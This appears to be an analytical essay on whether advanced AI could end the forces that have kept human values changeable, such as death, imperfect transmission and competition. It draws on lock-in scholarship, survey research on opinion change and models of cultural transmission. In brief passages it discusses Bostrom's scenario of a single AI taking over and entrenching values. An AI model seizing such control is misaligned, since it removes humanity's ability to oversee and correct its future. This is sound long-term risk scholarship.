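# Forces that kept human values open to change, and whether advanced AI removes them

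## What it means for values to stay open, and why AI might fix them

Human values, meaning what people treat as good, right or worth pursuing, have changed throughout recorded history, and rulers and religious movements have often tried to stop them changing. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched the Albigensian Crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 of them over twenty years, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill takes such cases as evidence that powerful people tend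 to entrench their views when they can.

Some of these campaigns worked in a narrow sense, since virtually no Cathars remain. But nobody has yet fixed a set of values worldwide or permanently. The Catholic Europe that destroyed the Cathars later split over Protestantism, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Confucianism lasted much longer. It began as a fairly obscure school of thought, rose under China's Han dynasty and then, according to an unofficial *short summary of what we owe the future*, stayed influential for more than a thousand years, though its dominance was only regional.

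People have put much effort into making their values permanent, with little success. One explanation is that human values stay open to change because people die, pass on their values imperfectly, and move between societies, and because those societies compete. If so, this openness has never depended on anyone wanting it, and a technology that changed these conditions could end it. Some philosophers and AI researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could be such a technology.

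### Plasticity and lock-in

Value plasticity is the degree to which the values that guide a society can still change. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares history to molten glass, which can still be shaped but may cool and set. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Eric Schliesser (2022) calls three of the book's claims contentious: that society is relatively plastic at present, that people can shape the values of the future, and that history follows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". The United States Constitution is a small example of this pattern. MacAskill told Patel in the podcast interview *Will MacAskill* that its drafters settled it in about four months and that its norms have lasted since.

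Value lock-in is the sharp loss of plasticity. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), an essay on how long AI could make an institution last, gives the most careful definition. Before a global value lock-in, powerful actors could end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever leave it. The definition also includes lock-ins that eventually end, if they last for millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is.

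Whether something is "very unlikely" depends on what the observer knows. Finnveden and his co-authors use the prediction that an extremely well-informed observer would make after watching millions of similar civilisations. The weather would still be random to this observer, but the prediction would not include uncertainty that comes only from our present ignorance. Someone can therefore say, without contradiction, that an institution has a 50% chance of being almost certain to last, because the 50% reflects our own ignorance.

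An older definition, from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". This leaves unclear for whom change must be almost impossible. Suppose a world government is staffed by AI officials who have full legal authority to rewrite the official creed at any time, but whose designers made sure they would never want to. Changing the creed would in one sense be trivially easy for them, yet it will never happen. Finnveden and colleagues avoid Ord's test because applying it requires first deciding which options such officials really have. MacAskill agrees with them, since a ruling group that could change course but predictably won't is one of the central cases he wants the term to cover.

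Their definition has its own drawbacks, one of which they acknowledge. It does not distinguish a dictator who rashly fixes his best guess from a society that has reflected for centuries, remains willing to listen, and is unlikely to hear anything new. It also has no sharp threshold, so lock-in comes in degrees. After lock-in, a world's regimes might still change a good deal, or cycle between boom and bust, while the range of futures open to it stays narrow.

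### Whose values have to stay open

A person's plasticity is her capacity to change her mind. A population can be plastic even if no one changes their mind, because its average view can move a long way as older people die and younger people with different opinions replace them. The definition of global value lock-in concerns only the actors who hold power.

A government's values can differ from those of its population. Elections loosely tie the two together in a democracy. A dictatorship removes that tie, so the society's openness to change depends increasingly on how open one person's mind is. A world under a single dictator could therefore meet the definition of fixed values even if its people held very different moral opinions, because those opinions would have no effect on what the powerful do. The dictator's death would matter a great deal, though, because there would be no large group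 in which individual differences average out.

MacAskill describes a stranger case, in which the population's values become fixed along with those of its rulers. He argues that if a regime could design its subjects, they would sincerely endorse it, and it would have little need to watch them. People usually picture a permanent tyranny as one that its subjects secretly hate.

### Four forces and three properties of AI

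Death removes both rulers and ordinary people, and their replacements see things somewhat differently. Transmission is imperfect, so children, pupils and converts acquire an altered version of what their elders tried to teach. Migration carries values from one society into another, where they mix. Through competition, some societies conquer, outgrow or impress others, whose norms then give way.

Finnveden and colleagues give a slightly different list, of things that have destabilised states. It includes foreign intervention and death, leaves out migration, and adds new technology and internal rebellion. They do not claim it is complete.

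The argument that AI could weaken these forces concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. AGI need not be cleverer than people. The argument depends on how AI systems store what they have learned. Developers train a model by adjusting a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights then determine how the model behaves, and they are stored as a computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, keep it for as long as there are machines to store it on, and start the same model again later.

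| Force that has kept values open | Property of AI that is supposed to remove it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Death | No ageing | An AI ruler or official never needs a successor; AI-driven medicine might also end ageing in people |
| Imperfect transmission | Exact copying | Each copy starts with the same weights as the original, and designers choose the preferences of new systems |
| Migration | Concentrated influence | If one power sets the values everywhere, migrants have no differing society to come from |
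| Competition | Concentrated influence | No rival remains to conquer the dominant power, outgrow it or offer a better example |

It is close to a plain fact that files can be copied exactly and do not age. Concentrated influence is a forecast about politics and economics, and nothing about software guarantees it, so half of the table depends on who ends up controlling AI.

The migration row also has the least support. The economist Robin Hanson quotes passages from the 2022 book in his review, Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. Those passages describe immigration as a way for a culture to gain power by drawing people in, not as something that unsettles the culture they join. The row is an inference from the book's claim that a world with a single value system would put much less pressure on those values to change.

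### The argument step by step

Put together, the 2022 book and the 2025 essay give roughly this argument:

1. Values have kept changing for identifiable reasons. People die, cannot determine the values of the generation that replaces them, and cannot build institutions that reliably pursue their goals afterwards. Rivals, rebels, new inventions and plain mistakes disrupt whatever plans they make.
2. These reasons reflect the limits of past technology and the presence of many rival powers. They are not laws of nature.
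3. AGI would lift the limits. Rulers could train an AGI to understand a constitution and enforce it, store its weights in many places, and reload the original to check whether later systems had departed from it. People might also live indefinitely, choose the preferences of the beings they create, and edit their own.
4. The disruptions would fade. Inventions would stop upsetting society near technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which nearly all important technologies exist. A hegemon, meaning a state, company or coalition that no rival can overrule, would face no outside pressure. Failing that, defence dominance (a situation in which holding territory is much cheaper than taking it) could freeze a balance among several powers.
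5. Some of the people in power would use these means, because staying in power helps with almost any goal.
6. They would not have to succeed all at once. A government sure of ten years in office could use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".
7. Events within the lifetimes of people now alive could therefore settle, to a large extent, which values guide the very long future.

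MacAskill argues that civilisation's history of constant change doesn't mean it will keep changing. He compares it to a ball on a roulette wheel, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot.

This answer shows that past flux does not guarantee future flux, which is enough to block the reply in its simplest form. But it gives no reason to think that history resembles a roulette wheel. The weather, by contrast, has varied for as long as the Earth has had an atmosphere and shows no sign of settling on one day's conditions. A roulette ball stops because friction drains its energy and nothing replaces it, so the comparison is only as good as the independent case that the sources of social change are running out. That case has to come from the steps about lifted limits and fading disruptions.

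They also have to identify all the important sources of change. If values also change for reasons that copying, long life and dominance don't affect, then removing the listed causes slows change without ending it. Hanson thinks there are such reasons, pointing out that firms and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. MacAskill told Patel that once leaders are immortal and face no competition, there is little reason left for values to shift, and that he thought the remaining sources of change could be accounted for too.

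### Where the argument came from

The oldest part of the argument that AI might fix values is the idea of a single dominant power. In the mid-2000s the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a world government, a dictatorship or an AI. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized a version in which a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity and has an incentive to take over. In a scenario like that, values become fixed as a result of the takeover.

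The physicist Jess Riedel (2021) posted *Value lock-in notes* on his website that July. The notes focus on the fixing of values itself and examine whether an AGI with stable goals could keep those goals permanently. MacAskill's book, which has a chapter on the topic, brought it to general readers in 2022. That October, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) published *AGI and lock-in* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The research organisation Forethought reissued it a year later.

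The scenario in their essay requires much less than Bostrom's. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, without a sudden leap, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up and arm a lasting institution. MacAskill's 2025 essay, also from Forethought, goes further by including routes that need no world government, such as treaties that AGIs enforce, or groups that each settle their own star systems and can then hold them indefinitely.

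### Feasible and likely are different claims

Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that lock-in would be feasible. They see a solid case that information could be preserved and that a dominant institution could fend off disasters and rebels, but they are less sure that AI systems will reliably hold the intended values and resist value drift, meaning change that the system's earlier self did not choose. They are most confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, and they estimate that one lasting trillions of years is more likely than not to be possible, leaving aside encounters with aliens.

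They are confident about the shorter span because an institution that feared drift could ban whole areas of philosophy or halt technological progress, and a stagnant world raises few questions that its founders did not foresee. Such measures make lock-in easier to achieve but much less attractive. If lock-in is feasible only in the sense that some sacrifice would achieve it, that is little evidence that people would choose it, and they accept that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goal they could not later revise. They also leave open the possibility that every institution that permits serious philosophy might converge on similar conclusions, in which case only those that forbade it could keep arbitrary values.

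Its argument that the world is likely to enter a stable state starts from long spans of time. Suppose there is a fixed chance *p* each year that this happens. The chance that the world is still open after *N* years is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. If *p* is one in a thousand (a number chosen for illustration), the world has about a 37% chance of staying open for a thousand years and less than a one in ten thousand chance of staying open for ten thousand years.

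The argument is weakest where it assumes that the yearly chance of entering a stable state stays constant. That chance might fall, perhaps because people build good safeguards, and if it fell fast enough the world could stay open indefinitely. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that a world in which every stable state has become permanently improbable must already have stabilised in some respect. The reply is fair, but it replaces the claim that society will eventually fix its values with the much weaker claim that society will eventually fix some of its features, which a lasting guarantee of openness would satisfy.

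Some people may also have motives to fix values. Some past authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence, and a libertarian group might want equally lasting protections for individual freedom. If AI makes social change much faster, leaders may also need far more stable institutions just to stay in power for their natural lifetimes. The essay judges that agreement between rival powers would be a larger obstacle than expense. It speculates that AI might lower that obstacle too, because parties who distrust each other could jointly build a system to enforce their compromise.

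MacAskill is more willing to give numbers. In the interview with Patel, he said this kind of control over the future was not very likely this century, and put it at something like 10%. By 2025 he expected uncertainty about how good or bad the long-run future will be (he speaks of its variance) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. The two figures measure different things, so he had not necessarily tripled his estimate. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the 2025 essay, he gave a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion (a burst of very rapid AI progress) will begin within ten years. Much of his case for lock-in this century depends on such an explosion, because it would produce the technologies of control within a few years or decades and could leave one country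 or alliance far ahead.

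## Death and generational turnover

The argument for lock-in begins with death, which has helped keep human values changing. How much it has done so depends on how often adults change their minds, which sociologists still dispute. A society could keep changing without any deaths if adults changed their minds readily. But if they hardly ever do, values have changed mostly because new generations replaced old ones, and a world in which people lived for centuries would be far more static than ours.

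### Two ways a population's view can change

Suppose 30% of adults approved of something in 1980 and 50% approve of it now. The whole rise could have come from older people dying and younger people reaching adulthood, without anyone changing their mind. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is the people born in the same span of years. Opinion can also shift through intracohort change, in which living people revise their views, so that the average view of those born in 1950, for example, changes over time. Both can happen at once, and they can move opinion in opposite directions.

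Much of the evidence comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), whose interviewers have put many of the same questions to fresh samples of American adults since 1972. Fresh samples can't reveal whether a particular person changed, but they do reveal whether people born around 1950 answered differently in 1980 and in 2010. In 1989 the sociologist Glen Firebaugh published a simple way of using them, called linear decomposition. It starts with a regression of the view on two variables:

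view = *a* + *b* × (survey year) + *c* × (birth year)

The slope *b* is the yearly shift among people with the same birth year. The slope *c* is the difference between people born one year apart who answer in the same survey. Multiplying each slope by the change in its variable splits the total:

intracohort change = *b* × (last survey year − first survey year)

cohort replacement = *c* × (average birth year in the last survey − average birth year in the first)

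The population's average birth year rises because old people die and young people come of age. If neither happened, the average would stay the same and the replacement term would be zero.

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied this to 39,772 GSS interviews. The share of Americans who said same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. The slope for survey year is about 0.6 percentage points a year, which gives 27.2 points of intracohort change over 45 years, or 57.9% of the total. Cohort replacement contributed 17.4 points, or 37.0%. The two linear trends don't capture the small remainder.

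The totals don't show how the process changed over time. Between 1973 and 1991, replacement raised acceptance by 4.8 points while intracohort change lowered it by 4.6, so overall opinion barely moved even though the population was turning over. From 2002 to 2018, both raised acceptance, and intracohort change contributed 21.0 points, more than twice as much as replacement.

Firebaugh's method has a weakness that more data can't fix. Any two of a person's age, their birth year and the current year determine the third, so a regression can't separate the effects of growing older, living through particular events and growing up in a particular period unless the researcher adds an assumption. The method leaves the effects of ageing mixed into both terms. The sociologist Michael Hout also warns against its assumption that opinions change in a straight line, because there are good theoretical reasons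 to expect uneven change.

Kranjac and Wagmiller also found that the replacement effect for the whole period shrank by 46% when they controlled for changes in education, religious attendance, race, region, family structure and political views. So a good part of the newer cohorts' contribution came from differences, on average, between their backgrounds and those of the people they replaced. This is still turnover, but it means that a new generation doesn't automatically bring a new outlook.

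### How often adults change their minds

To learn whether individuals change, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly. Between 2006 and 2014, GSS interviewers did this with three groups of adults, interviewing each person three times over four years. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used the results for 183 items, including views on race, gender, abortion and free speech, and habits such as going to church.

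They compared two accounts of how people come to give different answers. On the "active updating" account, a change of mind sticks, so a person's most recent answer is the best guide to the next one. On the "settled dispositions" account, each adult has a fixed tendency and the answers wobble around it, so what someone said four years ago is just as good a guide as what they said two years ago. To tell these apart, Kiley and Vaisey predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

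third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

If dispositions are settled, φ is one half, because both earlier answers are equally informative. The more lasting change there is, the closer φ gets to one. The other number, β, measures how predictable people's answers are.

One of their examples shows how little lasting change they found. Interviewers asked 2,259 people three times whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them changed their answer. If none of these changes had been lasting, about half of the 257 (some 129 people) should have given the new answer again the third time, but 147 did. The excess of about 18 people, under 1% of the sample, is the only sign of lasting change, and this question showed more lasting change than three-quarters of the others.

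About 40% of the 183 items showed no sign of updating. On most items, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change, and the share never exceeded 5%. Where age made a difference, younger adults usually updated more. People's placement of themselves as liberal or conservative showed no sign of updating after age 30.

The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed some updating during years when leading politicians were changing sides on the issue. Behaviour that other people can see and reinforce, such as churchgoing and party membership, also changed more durably than private attitudes.

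Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the analysis with a statistical technique that uses all three of each respondent's answers instead of only predicting the last. The settled-dispositions model fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. They count more than 500 questions, but these are the same 183 items, analysed separately in each of the three groups to give 536 data sets. The result shows that the earlier finding didn't depend on one technique, but the study adds no new respondents and doesn't cover a longer period.

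The panels cover only four years of an adult's life, and this matters more than the choice of technique. A rate of change that looks negligible over that period can add up. If 1% of adults made a lasting change every two years, all in the same direction, the average would move by five points in a decade. In practice people move both ways and much of this cancels, but the panels don't rule out a slow drift. The 2020 method also wouldn't detect a shift that moved everyone equally because, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge, the constant α would absorb it.

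Researchers who followed people for longer found more change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits from six long-running panel studies in five countries, and found strong evidence that people change persistently over their lives. These changes were small, though, compared with the stable differences between people.

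In *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes*, Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) used GSS surveys from 1972 to 2004 to challenge the stereotype that old people are rigid. They found significant change within cohorts among people aged 60 and over as well as among those aged 18 to 39. The surveys covered 46,510 people, according to Live Science's *Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age*, and attitudes moved more often in a liberal direction than a conservative one. But the Wilson Quarterly (2008) noted that older Americans had grown more conservative about premarital sex and divorce, and that many had started out so far to the right of the young that, as a group, they remained to the right of them.

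These findings conflict less than they seem to. Danigelis and colleagues tracked the averages of whole cohorts over three decades, and an average can drift a long way even when individuals' answers in any four-year period look like noise around a fixed point. A cohort's average can also move without anyone changing their mind, if people with one opinion die sooner. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, a preprint that pools 610 items from seven surveys in five countries, offers a similar explanation. According to an earlier version of its abstract, the dispute arose because researchers asked whether people change instead of how much. The later version finds that change within individuals is common but accounts for little of the lasting variation in what people think.

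There is a strong case that most adults end up with views fairly close to those they held at 30. But a society whose members never died could still change, though only slowly, if small changes in their views all went in the same direction.

### Issues that wait for turnover

Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, analyzed the 283 General Social Survey questions that had been asked at least four times over at least twenty years. Borrowing a metaphor from the survey's founder, James Davis, he treated differences between cohorts as the social climate and changes within them as the weather. Differences between cohorts were larger than those within cohorts for 195 questions (69%). Americans born in the 1980s and 1990s were more liberal than those born before 1930 on 60% of the questions and more conservative on 5%.

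Hout measured how well birth cohort and survey year each account for the spread of people's answers, which is a different quantity from Firebaugh's shares. His 69% therefore doesn't mean that replacement caused more than half of the change in each of those cases. On the morality of same-sex relations, for example, cohort scores higher than year on Hout's measure (0.20 against 0.15), yet in Kranjac and Wagmiller's decomposition of the same question, people changing their minds account for the larger part of the change. A cohort effect can be large in a survey because the oldest respondents differ greatly from the youngest, even when most of the recent change has come from people changing their minds.

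Opinion on some of the issues Americans fight over most hardly changed. Abortion ranked 237th of 283 variables by amount of change, and gun regulation ranked 251st. Turnover replaced much of the population during those 46 years, but it shifts average opinion only where newcomers differ from the people who leave.

Americans' views of marriage have changed both through cohort replacement, as younger generations take the place of older ones, and through people changing their minds. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. *How common is opinion change* (Vaisey 2023) attributes about 85% of this change to cohort replacement. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016 (Rosenfeld, *Moving a Mountain*). *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward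 Gay Marriage, 1988–2006* (Baunach 2011) attributes only about a third of the rise through 2006 to cohort replacement and the rest to people changing their minds.

The difference is probably real, but the 85% and the one-third are not measured on the same scale. Vaisey's slides use a model that accounts for age separately, then compares the variation between cohorts with the variation between survey years. If the 85% is a share of variance, as this set-up suggests, cohorts are spread only about 2.4 times as widely as years. The model could also attribute some real changes of mind to age. In *Changing Hearts and Minds*, Downey found that within almost every birth cohort, people became less likely to favour a ban on interracial marriage as they grew older. So living people changed their views on that issue too, and the 85% probably overstates how much of the change depended on deaths.

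How hard an issue is to discuss may partly explain how much opinion on it changes through generational replacement. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, compared 56 questions from the World Values Survey in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. For each question, they divided the variance explained by a model with only birth cohort by the variance explained by a model that also let each cohort's answers change over time. A ratio near one means that allowing for change within cohorts explains little more than birth cohort alone. The ratio tended to be higher for more sensitive questions.

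They suggest that people may build their worldviews around such beliefs and so protect them, or may discuss them too seldom to learn that others have changed their minds. Attitudes to homosexuality fit this account poorly, because the subject is not an easy one to discuss, yet attitudes changed within cohorts across many countries. But if the pattern generally holds, views on the moral questions people avoid discussing depend most on generational turnover to change, and they would be the first to stop changing if turnover stopped.

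### One funeral at a time

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins less because it convinces its opponents than because they eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. People usually paraphrase the remark as "science advances one funeral at a time".

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested the idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and compared their small research fields with similar fields whose stars were still alive. After a star's death, the star's collaborators published less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

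This supports Planck's remark in that the fields did move in new directions after a death, but undermines it in that the newcomers hadn't waited for most of their opponents to die. After a single leader died, scientists who had been reluctant to challenge that person came in. The economists found little sign that most stars had used control over journals or grants to keep rivals away, so the deterrent may have been mainly prestige. Citations don't measure whether a paper's claims are true, and the study doesn't show whether an orthodoxy fell. It does show that the death of one influential person can matter far more than the death of an average member of the field, a difference that cohort averages don't capture.

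### The arithmetic of turnover

A simplified example helps separate the effect of deaths from that of births. Suppose adult life lasts exactly 60 years, with equal numbers of people at every age. Nobody ever changes their mind, and from now on everyone who reaches adulthood holds a new value that no current adult holds.

Each year one-sixtieth of the adults die and the same number arrive, so after *t* years a share *t*/60 of the population holds the new value. It reaches half the population in 30 years and everyone in 60. If adult life doubles to 120 years and arrivals fall to keep the population the same size, the share is *t*/120 and reaching half takes 60 years.

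Now suppose that deaths stop but the same number of young adults keep arriving every year. After *t* years, there are *t* years' worth of newcomers alongside the original 60 years' worth of adults, so the new value's share is *t*/(60 + *t*). This share reaches half after 60 years, when the population has doubled. Ending death therefore delays the halfway point no more than doubling life with a stable population does. (If births grew in proportion to the population, the share would reach half sooner, in about 42 years.) The later stages are much slower. With constant arrivals, the new value takes 540 years to reach 90% of the population, compared with 54 years when people die after 60 years of adulthood. If births stop too, the new value never spreads.

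Births matter as much as deaths, and a society without death could still renew its opinions if it had room for more people. But this assumes that everyone has equal influence, and in most societies older people hold more of the wealth and senior posts. If only the oldest third of adults made the decisions, a new value held by younger people would not affect those decisions until its holders were old enough to make them.

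| What changes | Years until half of all adults hold the new value | Years until half of the oldest third hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: adult life lasts 60 years | 30 | 50 |
| Adult life lasts 120 years, population stable | 60 | 100 |
| Deaths stop, same number of newcomers each year | 60 | 300 |
| Deaths and births both stop | never | never |

The change takes 300 years because the original adults never die. They are always the oldest people alive, and they remain a majority of the oldest third until the population has grown to six times its starting size. For most of that time, the great majority of people would hold the new value while a shrinking minority of very old people made the decisions. If a society gives power by seniority, turnover among its most senior members matters much more than how fast opinion changes among everyone else.

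The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the marriage figures, because it limits how fast replacement alone can change opinion. In the 28 years between Rosenfeld's two dates, turnover at this rate would have replaced about 47% of adults. Even if all the newcomers had favoured same-sex marriage, and none of the original 11.6% who supported it had died, support would have reached only about 58%. It reached 59%, and the real newcomers were far from unanimous. Many living people must therefore have changed their minds, a conclusion that doesn't depend on the regressions. The limit is approximate because the American population isn't evenly spread across ages.

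Generational replacement is fast enough to explain slower changes. In Downey (2026), support for a law letting homeowners refuse a buyer because of race falls from about 65% in 1973 to under 20% in 2024. Replacement alone could have caused that drop over 51 years, although Downey expects changes this fast to have two causes, one of them replacement.

### When rulers die

Under a dictator, nothing need change for decades, and then a great deal can change within months of one death.

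The central argument of the economist Bryan Caplan's essay *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) is that succession was the weak point of totalitarian regimes. A ruler who has crushed every rival can't guarantee that his successor will share his convictions. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, but nobody conquered the Soviet Union or Communist China. Stalin died in 1953, and three years later his successor Nikita Khrushchev denounced him before a closed session of the party congress. Mao died in 1976, and by the end of the decade Deng Xiaoping had begun to open the economy and move away from his programme of permanent revolution. In each country the same party stayed in power while its leaders' aims and methods changed.

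North Korea's dictatorship survived the deaths of Kim Il-sung in 1994 and his son in 2011 without a change of direction comparable to China's. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz examined 79 rulers who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime outlasted the death in 92% of cases.

This weakens Caplan's argument less than it first appears, since the Soviet and Chinese regimes also outlasted their leaders, and a party or family can stay in power while its aims change. But the figure shows that dictatorships seldom end when the dictator dies. Ruling circles have an interest in staying united, and they often choose the successor.

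*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tests whether individual leaders affect economic growth by studying only those who died in office from illness or accident. When leaders fall for other reasons, the cause is usually something like a war or recession that would have changed the country anyway. Growth changed after the deaths in the study, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. The effect was strong in autocracies and hard to detect in democracies.

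Because luck helps decide whether an assassination attempt succeeds, *Hit or Miss?* (2009) compares attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. A move to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt on one failed. Growth rates and constitutions aren't values, and a violent death may have effects that an ordinary one doesn't. Still, both results, like Caplan's cases, suggest that who rules matters most where institutions constrain the ruler least.

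Ending ageing would probably lengthen the average dictator's rule only modestly, because most dictators leave office for other reasons, such as coups, revolts and rivals in their own party. For illustration, if a ruler faces an 8% chance each year of losing power in one of these ways and a 2% chance of dying naturally, the average rule lasts 10 years. Removing natural death raises it to 12.5. An estimate attributed to the futurist Anders Sandberg is similar, at about four extra years, but it deserves little weight by itself because it depends heavily on the assumed risks.

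Very long reigns are a greater concern than the average, however. In the same illustration, the chance that a ruler is still in power after 50 years rises from about one in 200 to one in 65 without ageing. The effect is larger for secure rulers. An old ruler who has eliminated all rivals might face a 1% yearly risk of overthrow and a 5% yearly risk of death. That ruler could expect about 17 more years in power, or a hundred without ageing.

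Stalin and Mao belonged to this secure group, since both held power until they died. Lock-in needs only one sufficiently powerful regime that lasts. Ending ageing would therefore do little to prolong the typical dictatorship, but it would greatly prolong the few that matter most for lock-in. An AI ruler that didn't age would have the same advantage.

### If people lived much longer

If ageing ended, people would still die from accidents, violence and some diseases. Suppose the yearly risk of death stayed at about one in a thousand for life, roughly the risk a young adult in a rich country faces today. The average adult would then live for another thousand years. If births fell to match deaths, newcomers would take nearly 700 years to make up half the population, against 30 in the simple example above. More births would speed up turnover, but the population would then have to keep growing,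 and people who expect to live for centuries might put off having children for a long time.

With turnover that slow, society's openness would rest mainly on people changing their minds. At present rates, a 60-year turnover moves average opinion by a little over three points a decade if the young adults who arrive differ by 20 points from the old people who die. Changes of mind could have a similar effect, since the GSS panels can't exclude a one-directional drift of at most about five points a decade on a typical question. So a very long-lived population might still change at about the present speed on issues where its members all moved the same way, as Americans did on gay rights. It would hardly move on issues where changes of mind mostly cancel out.

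It is unclear whether longer lives would also make people more willing to reconsider their values, and the answer depends on why adults settle in their views. If the cause is bodily ageing, a medicine that kept brains young might keep minds open as well. Kiley and Vaisey's results count somewhat against this, since updating on political identity had vanished by 30, well before old age. Lersch's findings are more encouraging. If people change as they pass through the stages of life, someone who lived for two hundred years might go through several careers and families, with more occasions to think again. But the oldest respondents in any of these surveys had lived for only about a century, so there is no direct evidence about lives that long.

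Replacing people in office is easier than changing their minds. Elected leaders already leave office while they are alive, and term limits or compulsory retirement can open up positions in courts, universities and company boards, as death has done until now. These rules would become much more important if people could otherwise keep their positions for centuries. They work best when a society adopts them early, because later the people with the power to pass them would be the ones who had to step down.

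## Imperfect transmission of values from person to person

New generations think differently from old ones partly because people cannot pass on their values directly. A child has to work out what her parents care about from what they praise and punish and what they say about it. She may guess wrong, or understand them perfectly and disagree. Transmission fidelity, or how closely a learner's values match those of the people she learned from, has always been imperfect among humans.

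Errors in copying can make values drift a little with every generation. But the errors can also cancel out, other people can correct them, or they can all lead back to the same values. Whether imperfect transmission has kept values open depends on which of these happens.

### Parents, elders, peers and texts

Researchers call learning from parents vertical transmission. Learning from teachers, priests and other elders is oblique transmission, and learning from peers is horizontal transmission. The terms come from epidemiology, according to *Chapter 6 Vertical and horizontal transmission*, part of an online guide to simulating cultural change. People pass genes only to their children, but they can pass on values by all three routes, which can make values spread faster.

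Values change in different ways depending on how they are passed on. When parents disagree, their child has to choose between them or blend their views. One preacher's departure from tradition can reach a whole village. Among peers, a new value can spread within a few years, without waiting for a new generation. A text keeps the same words for centuries, but its readers can't ask the writer what the words meant.

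How much each route contributes is hard to measure. Children often resemble their parents in religion and politics, but they also share their parents' genes and usually their neighbourhood and social class, so the resemblance doesn't prove that they learned their views from their parents.

### A model of learning from two parents

The geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the mathematical biologist Marcus Feldman worked out what vertical transmission does to a whole population. Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza (1976) studied skills that a child acquires with a probability that depends on whether one or both parents have them. Their 1981 book, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, treats the problem more generally. Applied to a value, the model is:

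p′ = b₃p² + (b₁ + b₂)p(1 − p) + b₀(1 − p)²

Here *p* is the share of the parents' generation who hold the value and *p′* is the share of their children who do. If people choose partners without regard to the value, both parents hold it in a share *p*² of couples, and neither does in a share (1 − *p*)². A child acquires the value with probability b₃ if both parents hold it, b₀ if neither does, and b₁ or b₂ if only one does, depending on whether that parent is the mother or the father.

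Suppose that b₃ is 0.9, b₁ and b₂ are both 0.5, and b₀ is 0.1. One child in ten then departs from parents who agree with each other. The squared terms cancel, leaving

p′ = 0.8p + 0.1

A value that everyone holds falls to 90% in the next generation, then to 82% and 76%, and tends towards 50%. Each generation removes a fifth of the remaining distance from 50%, whichever side of it the population started on. (With these numbers it wouldn't matter if people married only those who agreed with them, because the equation comes out the same.)

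When children always copy parents who agree, b₃ is 1 and b₀ is 0. If b₁ and b₂ also add up to 1, then p′ = p and the share never changes. But if children in mixed families adopt the value slightly more often than not, say with b₁ and b₂ at 0.6 each, it spreads from 10% of the population to more than half in twelve generations. So a society's values can change even when children always copy parents who agree, because children of parents who disagree still have to settle on something.

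*Cultural Transmission* (2020) presents the economists' version of this result, in which two traits compete in continuous time. The share *q* of people with one trait changes at the rate (*d* − *d*′)*q*(1 − *q*), where *d* and *d*′ measure how strongly parents with that trait and parents with its rival pass on their own. The trait that parents teach less strongly eventually disappears, and a small minority shrinks proportionally faster than a large one. Real minorities have been much more resilient. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier explain the difference by making *d* depend on parents' effort. Parents who know that their children will meet mostly outsiders have a reason to work harder at teaching them, so a minority's transmission can improve as the minority shrinks.

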